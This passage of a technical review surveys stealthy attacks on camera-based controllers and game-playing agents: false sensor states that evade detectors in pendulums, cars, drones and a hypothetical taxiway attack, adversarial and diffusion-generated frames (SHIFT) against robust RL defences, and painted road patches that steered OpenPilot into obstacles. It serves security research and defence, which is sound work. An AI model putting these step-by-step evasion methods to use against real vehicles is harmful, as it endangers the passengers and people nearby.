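A controller that corrects deviations quickly helps hide the attack. An imperfect estimate or a nonlinear plant adds a small error to the displayed state at every step, and the controller removes these errors just as it would remove real deviations. Suppose the errors add 0.01 per step in the one-variable example. With a closed-loop factor of 0.8, the displayed state settles 0.05 from zero. With a slower controller and a factor of 0.95, it settles 0.2 from zero, which is much easier to notice. The controller's speed matters much less when everything is linear and the attacker makes no such errors.

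An accurate perception network helps the attacker for a similar reason. Khazraei and colleagues found that for a linear plant with a linear control law, their upper limit on the detector's advantage falls as the network's error shrinks. A defender could raise this limit by using a worse network or a slower controller, but either would make the machine less safe in normal operation. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) proposes a control policy that reduces the risk of stealthy attacks while the machine runs.

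The theorem for imperfect estimates shows only that the attack is ε-stealthy for some ε, which could be close to 1, and an attack with ε = 0.9 may be very easy to detect. The computed limit on ε also rises with the length of the attack. Khazraei and colleagues show that the attacker can make ε as small as desired by starting with a smaller offset, but they prove this only for a perfect estimate or a linear plant. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a machine that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable.

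### A pendulum and a car

The first case study is a simulated pendulum, with a mass of 0.2 kg and a radius of 0.3 metres, that a motor must hold upright. A controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) maps camera pixels and the measured angular velocity to a torque. The attacker starts with an offset of 0.001 in both angle and angular velocity, then redraws the rod in each image at the false angle.

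Both strategies drove the pendulum into the unsafe region. With Strategy II, and with Strategy I when the estimation error was at most 0.05, the gap between readings and predictions looked the same as in normal operation. Larger estimation errors in Strategy I made the gap more visible. According to its linearised equations, the pendulum falls from an offset of this size to one radian (57 degrees) in about two seconds.

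The second case is a car travelling at 25 metres per second. Its controller, also trained by reinforcement learning, steers using camera images of the lane lines and a heading sensor. The attacker starts with a false offset of 1 millimetre in position and 0.001 radians in heading, then shifts each image sideways by the number of pixels needed to match the false state. Khazraei and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also choose the best match from a library of recorded road images. The car moved away from the lane centre, to the left or right depending on the sign of the initial offset. Over 1,000 runs, two standard detectors raised alarms about as often under attack as before it.

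This car is only mildly unstable. With the wheels straight, a small heading error makes it drift sideways at a constant rate, while the pendulum's error grows exponentially. At 25 metres per second, a heading error of 0.001 radians makes the car drift at 2.5 centimetres per second, so it takes about 40 seconds to drift one metre.

The paper's checks of its own conditions are less convincing than its simulations. For the pendulum, it lists 0.33 for how fast the plant's response changes and 0.2 for the range of normal states, so the plant's term alone is at least 0.066. That is above the limit of 0.057, although the paper reports that the condition holds. Either one of the constants is misprinted or the attack succeeded where the theorem doesn't apply. For the car, the paper repeats the pendulum's value of ‖B‖, 0.556, which would bring the left side of the condition up to the limit of 0.032.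 Linearising the car's equations gives a ‖B‖ of about 0.18 and a left side of about 0.010, so the condition probably holds for the car.

### A hidden heading offset on the taxiway

Under the two equations that Katz and colleagues used, the taxiing aircraft drifts in the same way as the car. Nobody appears to have tried the following attack, but its effect is easy to calculate.

The attacker displays a heading that is 1° less than the true one. The controller turns the aircraft until the displayed heading is zero, which leaves the real aircraft pointing 1° to the side. At 5 metres per second, it drifts sideways at 5 × sin 1° = 0.087 metres per second. The attacker subtracts the accumulated drift from the displayed position, so the images keep showing an aircraft on the centreline. The real aircraft reaches the edge of the runway, 10 metres away, after about 115 seconds.

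Falsifying only the heading would have almost no effect, because the images would still show the aircraft's true position and the controller would steer back as soon as the aircraft drifted. Under the steering law from the safety proof, a constant heading error of 1° shifts where the aircraft settles by only 0.59 metres.

This attack is slower than the pixel attacks in the flight simulator, which took 11 to 26 seconds, and it covers about 570 metres of runway. Starting with 0.1° would make the first false frame harder to notice but would require 5.7 kilometres, which is longer than nearly any runway. The images must also change a great deal, because near the end the camera is at the edge of the runway while the controller receives a view from the middle. In principle, the generator built for the safety proof could produce these views.

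### Keeping the other sensors consistent

A satellite receiver accurate to a few metres would give a position that conflicts with those images before the aircraft reached the edge. In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) measured how much such a second source of information matters for a simulated drone. The drone uses a downward-facing camera to follow or land on a vehicle that carries a square marker. It also has satellite positioning (GPS) and inertial sensors, which measure its motion.

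The attacker creates a false image by moving and resizing the marker in it. In a simple camera model, a marker of width l at distance Z, displaced sideways by X, appears f·l/Z pixels wide and f·X/Z pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a half-metre marker 10 metres below the drone appears 50 pixels wide, and to fake a sideways displacement of 1 metre, the attacker moves it 100 pixels.

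When the attacker falsified the images and the other sensors together, the drone ended up 3 metres from its correct path while following the vehicle, and 1 metre from the marker while landing. Each attack stopped when the vehicle left the camera's view. Two detectors, one of them a neural network, raised alarms about as often as they did in normal operation, though each task was run only ten times. With an initial offset of 0.1 instead of 0.01, detection rates in the two tasks rose from about 1% to between 26% and 79%.

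Falsifying only the images was much riskier for the attacker. In one of the two tasks, the standard detector caught a displacement of 0.2 metres in 1% of cases, no more than its false-alarm rate. It caught 0.4 metres in 79% of cases and 0.6 metres in all of them. An independent position sensor that the attacker cannot reach therefore limits the damage, even when every image looks normal.

### Attacks without a model of the machine

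The attacker doesn't always need the plant's equations. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2024) describes an attack that adds a false position, growing at a constant rate, to a drone's GPS readings. Under the paper's equations of motion, a drone that drifts at constant velocity tilts and turns just as it would without the drift, so the attacker can leave the inertial sensors alone. In simulation, a drone flying a square with 100-metre sides finished 10 metres from its intended endpoint when the false drift was 0.05 metres per second. Alarm rates stayed close to normal over 5,000 runs. The attack is the GPS counterpart of the hidden heading offset, and it works because drift at a constant speed looks the same in almost any vehicle.

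In October 2026, ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed at Ohio State University went further in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, training a neural network to learn the attack from recordings of normal driving. The attack falsifies sensor signals, not images. The generator produces readings as far from the true ones as it can while keeping them close to what a second network expects. It pushed a simulated car 2.51 metres out of its lane and evaded five detection systems. In a test that connected real-time truck hardware to a simulation, it changed the speed by about 8 km/h. The stealth guarantees cover only detectors that measure how far readings are from predictions.

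Ud din and colleagues also analyse what happens when the attacker keeps that gap small and constant. On a stable plant, the resulting error levels off. On a plant like the car, where errors neither shrink nor multiply on their own, the error keeps growing. On an unstable plant it would multiply, but they argue that the false signal must then grow so fast that it reveals the attack.

This seems to contradict the finding that unstable plants are the most exposed, but the objection probably applies to an attacker who has learned only from recordings of normal operation, which contain no examples of the machine running away. An attacker who knows the plant can compute the difference between true and false readings exactly. In the one-variable example, that difference does grow by 1.1 per step, but the readings that reach the detector stay near zero.

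## Game-playing agents, from noise on each frame to realistic false frames

The false images of a pendulum or a car in the previous section followed known equations of motion. Video games rarely have such equations, but a generative model can learn from recorded play which frame is likely to come next. In November 2025, a team from Tulane University and Fudan University used such a model to feed false frames to game-playing agents. By then, researchers had been attacking these agents with pixel noise for almost nine years, and the newest defences withstood nearly all of these attacks.

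### Noise on every frame

In February 2017, Huang and colleagues published the first study of adversarial images shown to fully trained agents. The agents played four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and were trained with one of three reinforcement learning methods, deep Q-learning, TRPO or A3C. Deep Q-learning, which the taxiway attacker also used, trains a deep Q-network (DQN) to predict the total reward Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, which in this literature is usually the frame itself. A DQN agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. TRPO and A3C train a network that outputs a probability for each action.

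With the fast gradient sign method and a budget of 0.001 per pixel, the agents often lost half their score or more. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. However, a change this small disappears when software stores the frame in ordinary 8-bit form, so an attacker would have to alter the pixel values after that stage, just before they enter the network.

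### Fewer frames and fewer pixels

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (May 2017), Kos and Song examined how often an attacker has to interfere. They attacked an A3C agent that played Pong from 42-by-42-pixel frames. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent. Noise of up to 0.05 ruined its play, as did perturbations of only 0.001 made with the fast gradient sign method.

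Kos and Song found that perturbing only every tenth frame did little damage, but reusing each perturbation on the next nine frames worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. They also tried attacking only when the agent predicted high future reward, which happens when it is about to score. This attack altered about 120 frames per game, compared with 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, and was much more effective, so timing mattered more than the number of perturbed frames, as it did on the taxiway.

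Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, restricted the attacker further. Their attacker can only query the network, and changes a few pixels in a few frames. To find the pixels, they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of ten candidate changes, recombines and randomly alters them, and repeats for up to 400 queries. Each candidate's score is

D = (highest probability of any other action) − (probability of the original action)

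If D is positive, the agent acts differently. For example, an agent might assign a probability of 0.6 to moving right. If a changed pixel lowers this to 0.4 and raises the probability of moving left to 0.45, D is 0.05 and the agent moves left.

To choose frames, Qu and colleagues measured the agent's uncertainty with the normalised entropy

ζ = −Σ p(a) · log p(a) / log m

where m is the number of actions. It is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when all actions are equally likely. They attacked frames with a low ζ, on the assumption that a confident choice is one that matters. In Pong, ζ is low when the ball is near the paddle and close to 1 when it is far away.

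The experiments covered six Atari games and four training methods. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, changing one pixel out of 7,056 more than halved the score of all four agents. In the most extreme case, changing one pixel in about six of 535 frames cut a DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. Breakout gives the player five lives, so the attack changed roughly one frame per life, timed to make the agent miss the ball. These attacks change few pixels, but the change to a pixel may be as large as black to white.

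### Training agents to ignore noise

Kos and Song found that an agent could learn to resist the fast gradient sign method by training on perturbed frames. Such training did not protect agents against stronger attacks. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used an attack that took ten small gradient steps and changed each pixel by at most 1/255, or one brightness level. DQN agents that had trained with half their frames under attack got the worst possible scores in Pong and Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road.

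Zhang and colleagues therefore began with a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the game is in state s, and the attacker shows the agent a frame ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). The agent acts on ν(s), but the game continues from s. In the experiments, B(s) contains every frame within the pixel budget. In this model, the attacker sees the true state and follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

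For any agent, this model has a worst attacker, which reinforcement learning can approximate. But there may be no agent that does best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues construct a game with three states in which the attacker always shows the agent the wrong state. The agent that would be optimal without an attacker then earns no reward, while one that acts at random still earns some.

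They also prove that an attack costs the agent at most

α · (largest total variation distance between its action probabilities on s and on any frame in B(s))

with α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · (largest reward), where γ is the discount applied to each later step. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, while the attack can never cost more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the probabilities change by less than about 1%. For a DQN agent, which always takes its top-ranked action, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the aim is simply that no permitted frame changes the top-ranked action. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for this to the training loss:

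Σ over s of max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

Here a* is the best action on the clean frame. The penalty falls as a*'s lead over the other actions on the worst permitted frame ŝ grows, and stops falling once the lead reaches c. Without an attack, the resulting agent, SA-DQN, and an ordinary DQN agent both scored a perfect 21 in Pong. Under attack, SA-DQN still scored 21, while the ordinary agent lost every point and scored −21.

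*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) introduced WocaR-DQN, which also estimates the lowest total reward the agent could get under any attack within the budget, and trains the agent to raise it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced a method that alternates between training the agent and training an attacker, which takes too much computation for large image-based games. All three methods assume that the attacker can only use a limited set of frames around the true one. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN also require the size of the budget to be known before training.

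### Restoring the true frame

A frame with noise on every pixel is almost never one the game could draw. Sun and Zheng (2024) used this fact to build a defence called DP-DQN in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*.

1. Train a diffusion model on frames from games without an attacker.
2. When a frame arrives, add a little random noise and run the model's denoising steps. Repeating this gives a set M of possible true frames.
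3. For each action, find its lowest value over all frames in M. Take the action for which this lowest value is highest: a = argmax over a of min over m in M of Q(m, a).

In Pong, for instance, M might contain one frame with the ball high and another with it low. If moving up is worth 1 in the first frame and −1 in the second, moving down is worth −1 and 1, and staying put is worth 0.1 in both, the agent stays put.

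The defence still assumes that the attacker adds bounded noise, but its designer doesn't need to know the bound. Sun and Zheng trained their agent with a noise budget of 1/255 and tested it with budgets of up to 15/255, averaging its scores over ten games under a gradient attack.

| Agent | Pong, no attack | Pong, 1/255 | Pong, 15/255 | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, 1/255 | Freeway, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
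| DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 21.6 |
| DP-DQN | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 28.8 | 29.1 | 28.9 |

Sun and Zheng found that WocaR-DQN had stopped responding to the traffic in Freeway and always moved forward, which earns about 21 points, so its score of 21.6 is not a sign of robustness.

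Restoration accounts for nearly all of DP-DQN's success in Pong. Under the strongest attack at 15/255, an agent scored −21 with the worst-case rule alone, 18.8 with restoration alone, and 19.3 with both.

A second diffusion defence, DMBP, restores each frame using the frames before it, without changing the agent. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), users must set the number of denoising steps by hand to suit the kind and scale of noise, so they need some idea of the attack in advance.

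### Noise that leaves the meaning intact

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues at Tulane and Fudan, 2025) argues that these defences looked stronger than they were because bounded noise barely changes what a picture shows. Two of the paper's four authors had designed DP-DQN. If a pedestrian is 60 brightness levels lighter than the road, an attack limited to changes of 15 levels can't hide him, and a false pedestrian drawn within the same limit would be faint. Once a diffusion model has removed the noise, the agent sees the true scene again.

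Ezgi Korkmaz had already shown in 2023 that agents trained against noise remain vulnerable to changes that an attacker can choose without knowing the agent, as *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) recounts. When Sun and colleagues tested some of these changes in Pong, rotating the picture by one degree cut SA-DQN's score to −18, and shifting it by one pixel cut the score to −21. DMBP scored 14.6 and 17.8 in the same tests, perhaps because these changes leave the ball in the same place relative to the paddles.

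The argument holds for the L∞ budgets these defences are built to withstand, but not for every norm. In 2017, Huang and colleagues used an L1 budget to draw a false ball in Pong, which changes the meaning of the frame. The published Atari tests of SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and DP-DQN used L∞ noise.

### Four properties of a false frame

Sun and colleagues call a frame valid if some sequence of play from the start of the game leads to it. They define four properties of a false frame s̃.

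- It is realistic if its distance from the nearest valid frame is at most δ₁.
- It is semantics-changing if its nearest valid frame is not the true frame.
- It is history-aligned if its nearest valid frame could follow the last k frames that the agent saw.
- It is trajectory-faithful if the last k frames the agent saw are close to the true ones, with distances that add up to at most δ₂.

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian is standing. A false frame without the pedestrian is realistic and changes the meaning of the scene. It is also faithful if the pedestrian takes up few pixels. But if the agent saw the pedestrian a moment ago, the frame is not aligned with the agent's history.

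The second definition is broader than its name suggests. It also covers a frame in which the pedestrian stands one pixel further left, because the nearest valid frame is different, even though the car should still brake. Computing any of these properties exactly would require the full set of valid frames, so the experiments use substitutes.

### How SHIFT draws a frame

The attack, called SHIFT, uses a diffusion model that learns to predict the next frame from the last four frames and actions. It starts from random noise x and removes some of it at each step i. In the standard formulation, the mean of the next, slightly cleaner image is

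μ(i) = [ x(i) − β(i)/√(1−ᾱ(i)) · ε(i) ] / √(1−β(i))

where β(i) is the noise level from the forward process, ᾱ(i) is the product of all the factors 1 − β up to step i, and ε(i) is the network's estimate of the noise in the image. Three kinds of guidance shape the result.

The first keeps the frame consistent with a history τ. During training, Sun and colleagues leave out the history a tenth of the time, so the network learns to estimate noise with or without it. The attack combines the two estimates:

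ε(i) = Γ(i) · ε(x(i), i, τ) + (1 − Γ(i)) · ε(x(i), i)

The tested version takes five steps, over which the weight Γ rises from 0.3 to 0.8, so the history has the most influence towards the end, as the details form.

The second kind of guidance makes the frame harmful by shifting the mean to

μ(i) − σ(i)² · ∇ log Q(s, π(x(i)))

Here σ(i)² is the variance of the noise added at this step, s is the true frame, and π(x(i)) is the action the agent would take if it saw x(i), the unfinished false frame. The gradient is with respect to the pixels of x(i). In Pong, suppose the ball is heading for the top of the screen, so moving up has a value of 0.9 and moving down has a value of −0.8. The guidance pushes the image towards a frame that makes the agent move down, such as one with the ball near the bottom.

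Sun and colleagues prove that the two kinds of guidance can be added in this way, but the derivation treats the value Q as a probability, which it isn't. The logarithm of Q is also undefined when Q is negative, as it often is in Pong. Their algorithm instead uses the gradient of Q itself, multiplied by a strength that they set by hand for each game and, in several games, for each group of defences.

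The third kind keeps the frame realistic. An autoencoder that has learned only from clean frames tends to reconstruct unusual ones badly. After each step, the attack moves the image in the direction that lowers the reconstruction error:

x ← x − ∇‖x − AE(x)‖

### An edited scene and an imagined one

SHIFT has two versions, which give the diffusion model different histories. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so its frames follow the real scene apart from a few edits. It removes the pedestrian at the crosswalk, and in Freeway it can add a car, which makes the player wait for no reason.

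SHIFT-I uses the frames that the agent has seen, including the false ones, and leaves out the agent's last action to give the model more freedom. Its frames follow each other smoothly but drift away from reality. They show the car already past the crosswalk while the real car is still approaching it. SHIFT-I resembles the false-state attacks on pendulums and cars, except that the attacker learns the motion from recordings.

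Both versions can limit the attack to important moments, when the best and worst actions differ most in value. At an attack frequency of 0.25, SHIFT-O alters at most a quarter of the frames and shows the agent the true ones otherwise. SHIFT-I must keep its imagined sequence of frames continuous, so it also generates the remaining frames, but without guidance from Q.

### What the attacks did to each defence

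Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT in four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim, all with greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels. They included CAR-DQN, a 2024 training method that reduces the largest error in the agent's value estimates. The table gives average scores over ten runs with every frame attacked. O and I are the two versions of SHIFT.

| Agent | Pong O | Pong I | Freeway O | Freeway I | Doom O | Doom I | AirSim O | AirSim I |
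|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | −354.0 | −318.0 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | −375.0 | −337.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | −299.6 | −310.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | −335.0 | −336.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | −116.4 | −303.0 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
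| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | −184.8 | −302.0 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Agents lost nearly all their points in the other two games, keeping at most 20 of 680 in BankHeist and 1,100 of 13,500 in RoadRunner.

In Pong, DP-DQN scores 19.7 under heavy noise but about −21 when the false frames are clean pictures with the ball in the wrong place. Its diffusion model has little to repair in such pictures, so every frame in the set M also shows the ball in the wrong place. The worst-case rule then offers no protection because the true frame isn't in M.

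The attack also works on agents that don't use Q-learning. In a highway simulator with continuous steering and acceleration, an agent trained with PPO, another common method, scored 22.5 with DMBP and no attack. A noise attack reduced this to 16.8, SHIFT-O to 4.4 and SHIFT-I to 2.5.

The Freeway results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests when it calls the attack effective against even the most sophisticated defences. Under SHIFT-O, four of the five defended agents scored between 19.4 and 22.0, close to the 21 points an agent earns by always moving forward, so the attack made the game images nearly useless to them but did little further harm. The table gives a score without an attack only for the undefended agent. DP-DQN scored 28.8 in Freeway without an attack in the 2024 tests, and compared with that, its loss under SHIFT-O is about a quarter.

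Occasional edits did much less damage in some games. With SHIFT-O at a frequency of 0.25, five of the six agents in Doom scored between 55 and 65 points out of 75. DP-DQN scored 28.0 in Freeway, about the same as without an attack.

SHIFT-I did more damage in Freeway when it used less guidance from Q. Against DMBP, the agent scored 19.2 when every frame was guided, 14.6 at guidance frequencies of 0.5 and 0.25, and 13.8 at 0.15. Most of the harm may come from hiding the real road rather than from the choice of what to show instead. An attack with no guidance would test this, and so would showing the agent a recording of an earlier game. The recording would be perfectly realistic and much easier to produce. Sun and colleagues compared SHIFT with noise, rotations and shifts, but not with either of these attacks.

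### How well the false frames hide

Sun and colleagues measured the stealth of their attack on DP-DQN in Freeway. As a substitute for history alignment, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far brightness has to move to turn one frame into the next. They used SSIM and LPIPS to compare the false frame with the true one. LPIPS uses the features of a trained vision network and, unlike SSIM, is lower for more similar images.

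| Attack | Score | Actions changed | Reconstruction error | Wasserstein distance (× 10⁻³) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| Noise, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 1.63 | 0.746 | 0.167 |
| Rotation by 1° | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 | 0.80 | 0.824 | 0.035 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.990 | 0.018 |

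The rotation changed more of the agent's actions than SHIFT-O did but lowered its score far less, presumably because SHIFT-O changes the actions that matter for the score.

The low reconstruction error is weak evidence of realism, because SHIFT adjusts its frames to lower that error. The error of 3.45 for the faintest noise is also odd. If pixels range from 0 to 1, noise of 1/255 on all 7,056 of them moves the frame by at most 0.33. Unless the autoencoder reacts strongly to faint noise, real frames must have an error of about 3. SHIFT's frames would then have suspiciously low errors, and a detector that flags unusually low errors as well as high ones might catch them.

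Two detectors based on the Wasserstein distance caught all the noise attacks at 15/255 but neither version of SHIFT. Sun and colleagues also tried DIRE, a method for recognising images made by diffusion models. It flagged more than 95% of ordinary generated frames but less than 5% of SHIFT's. They suspect that the guidance from Q pushes the frames away from what a diffusion model would normally produce. The detector was trained on clean frames and ordinary generated ones, so adding SHIFT's frames to the training data might improve detection.

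### Can an attack have all three properties?

Sun and colleagues describe a trilemma in which current attacks achieve only two of three properties: changing the meaning, aligning with the history and staying faithful to the true frames. Faint noise doesn't change the meaning. SHIFT-O breaks with the history when an object suddenly vanishes, and SHIFT-I drifts away from the true frames.

This describes existing methods and doesn't prove that no attack could do better. The measurements also show little trade-off. SHIFT-O's frames are slightly closer to the true frames than those with the faintest noise are, and the Wasserstein distances of the two attacks differ by less than the variation between runs.

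The definitions also seem to allow all three at once. Suppose the attacker hides a small pedestrian from the moment he would first come into view. The agent has never seen him, so his absence fits the history. Only a few pixels differ from the true frames, but the altered frames no longer show the pedestrian the car should brake for. The conflict arises when the attacker begins after the agent has seen the object. An attacker with time to prepare can avoid it, at least until something else in the scene, such as another car stopping for the pedestrian, reveals the deception.

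### What the attacker has to know

SHIFT assumes a very capable attacker, who knows the agent's network and every defence, sees the true state in real time and can replace any frame. In these games the state is the frame, so anyone who controls the link between camera and network can already see it. Knowing the agent's values Q is a stronger requirement, and the experiments don't test an attacker who has to guess them. Sun and colleagues call the attack "policy-agnostic" because the diffusion model needs no retraining for a new agent, but the guidance still uses that agent's value estimates.

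Speed is another obstacle. On a desktop graphics card, SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds to generate a small grey frame, ten times as long as a gradient attack. Sun and colleagues also tested it with the standard type of diffusion model, which took about five seconds per frame. At 0.2 seconds, the attack could keep up with the taxiing aircraft, which took one picture per second, but not with the braking car, which took twenty. A simulated game pauses until the next frame is ready. Colour images from a full-size camera would take longer to generate on the same hardware.

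### Work since SHIFT

No defence published by early December 2026 appears to have withstood SHIFT, and much of the newer work still assumes bounded noise. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, November 2026) returned to the worst-case rule behind DP-DQN and tested it on two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, none with camera images. Most of the protection came from applying the rule when the agent acts, and little from using it in training. The agent keeps a set of possible states that is guaranteed to contain the true one as long as the attacker stays within the budget. The paper explicitly excludes diffusion attacks such as SHIFT, which would break that guarantee.

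Training an agent on SHIFT's frames could fail as a defense. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for attacks in general, one that is too strong during training makes the task unsolvable, so the agent learns nothing. SHIFT-I comes close to this extreme because its frames soon contain almost no information about the real game. An agent that sees only these frames can hardly do better than one without a camera, which in Freeway scores about 21 by always moving forward. To do better, it would need information that the attacker doesn't control. Sun and colleagues note that even one true frame can expose the imagined game if it arrives before the harm is done.

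## Marks and objects placed in view of cars and drones

SHIFT requires the attacker to control the link between camera and network. An attacker who paints a road, prints a poster or carries an object needs no access to the vehicle but cannot control individual frames. In the loop equation, this attacker changes the environment e once, and the camera turns that change into different pixels at every step. The mark or object must also keep working while the vehicle reacts to it.

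### Black lines on a simulated road

Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, searched for black lines on the road that would make a simulated car leave its lane or crash. They chose lines because these look much like tyre marks and would confuse few human drivers. They attacked two end-to-end driving networks supplied with the CARLA simulator, one trained by imitating human drivers and the other by reinforcement learning.

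Pixel-by-pixel gradient methods don't suit this problem, because they change the whole image and nobody can paint such a change on a road. Boloor and colleagues instead moved a line step by step from one side of the road to the other and rotated it through 180 degrees at each position. They also tried pairs of parallel lines with different gaps. For each pattern they simulated the drive and added up the steering commands:

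total = Σ θ(t), over all frames t in which the mark is visible

A positive θ steers right, so a very low total means a long or sharp left turn. Optimizing the sum favors repeated errors in the same direction, which take a car out of its lane.

Right turns were by far the most dangerous, while the cars seldom left the road or hit anything on straight roads and left turns. Double lines caused more serious failures than single ones. The imitation network was more robust than the other, though some patterns caused both to fail. For the right turn, Boloor and colleagues compared 375 double-line patterns. The patterns with the lowest steering totals looked much like those that caused the hardest collisions, and the patterns that worked most reliably across different conditions had angles within a narrow range.

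To find out why the lines worked, Boloor and colleagues traced the 200 strongest responses in one of the imitation network's middle layers back to the pixels that caused them. On a right turn without the painted lines, the steering command was +0.58 and the responses followed the yellow centre line. With the lines, the command was −0.18 and the responses came mostly from the paint. In an ordinary left turn, the command was −0.24 and the strongest responses came from the curb. The network therefore seems to have partly responded to the lines as it would to a curb or barrier, by steering away. This would also help explain why left turns were safer, since steering left to avoid a false curb is roughly what a left turn requires. The researchers take the similarity to the ordinary left turn as confirmation that the network treated the lines as a curb, but they compared only one frame per situation.

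Each simulated drive took 20 to 40 seconds, which limits how many patterns a plain sweep can cover. Six adjustable values with ten settings each would need a million drives, or almost a year on one simulator. In an extended version that October, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, switched to Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the patterns already tested and uses it to predict a score, with a margin of uncertainty, for every untested one. It then tests the pattern with the highest expected improvement:

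E[ max(0, score − best score so far) ]

Suppose the best score so far is 10. A pattern with a predicted score of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.20. A second pattern with a predicted score of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 has an expected improvement of 0.76, so the program tries the second pattern first. The search found lines that also worked on straight roads, and others that made the car follow a path chosen by the attacker, such as a left turn where the route went right. All of these results are from simulations.

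### One pattern, many views

Under the simple camera model used earlier for the drone's marker, a sign 0.75 metres wide is 17 pixels across at 45 metres and 150 pixels across at 5 metres. The same print must therefore mislead the network both when it covers about 300 pixels and when it covers more than 20,000.

The usual approach, expectation over transformation, picks the pattern p that does the most damage on average over many simulated views:

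maximise E[ J(scene with T(p) in it) ]

Here J is the loss from the first section, and T is a random combination of distance, angle and lighting. A pattern that works well on average may still fail over the few metres that determine whether the car stops or turns.

Random views also don't account for how the car responds to the mark. If a mark makes the car steer right, the mark appears farther to the left in the next frame. The car's camera soon captures a pattern designed for the original path from positions that the designer never considered.

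### A production lane-keeping system

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in more than 80 car models. The attack uses a fake road-repair patch whose surface looks dirty. It counts as successful if the car drifts 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds, which is an average driver's reaction time. Those distances take a typical car over the lane line.

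A single misread frame barely moves the car sideways, because this system can change the steering angle by only 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. Sato and colleagues calculate that one fooled frame shifts the car by at most 0.3 millimetres at 72 km/h. The drift grows quickly if the error persists. If the steering keeps turning at the maximum rate, a car with a typical steering ratio of 15 and a wheelbase of 2.7 metres drifts about 9 centimetres in half a second and 73 centimetres in a full second.

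To design a patch that keeps working as the car moves, researchers predicted the car's path from its steering and warped recorded camera images to show the view from each predicted position. They then optimised the patch to bend the lane lines that the network detects, because the software that converts those lines into steering provides no usable gradient.

The main test used 40 ten-second recordings of real driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads, with one attack to the left and one to the right in each. The patches and the car's response were simulated. Between 97.5% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on how faint the pattern was, and the successful ones took about 0.9 seconds on average. That is close to the shortest time the steering allows, so the patches must have kept the car steering one way almost continuously.

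Modelling the car's response made the patches much more successful. At the longest length tested, the full method succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 50% for patches designed from random views of a single frame. At the shortest, the rates were 66% and 0%.

Sato and colleagues also tested parts of the attack physically:

- They printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's real camera at them. The system chose a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had predicted. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions, but the camera did not move.
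- In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions in each scene.
- On a dead-end road, they drove a real Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h and fed the false lane data directly into its software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs and in none of ten runs without the attack. Its automatic emergency braking never engaged.

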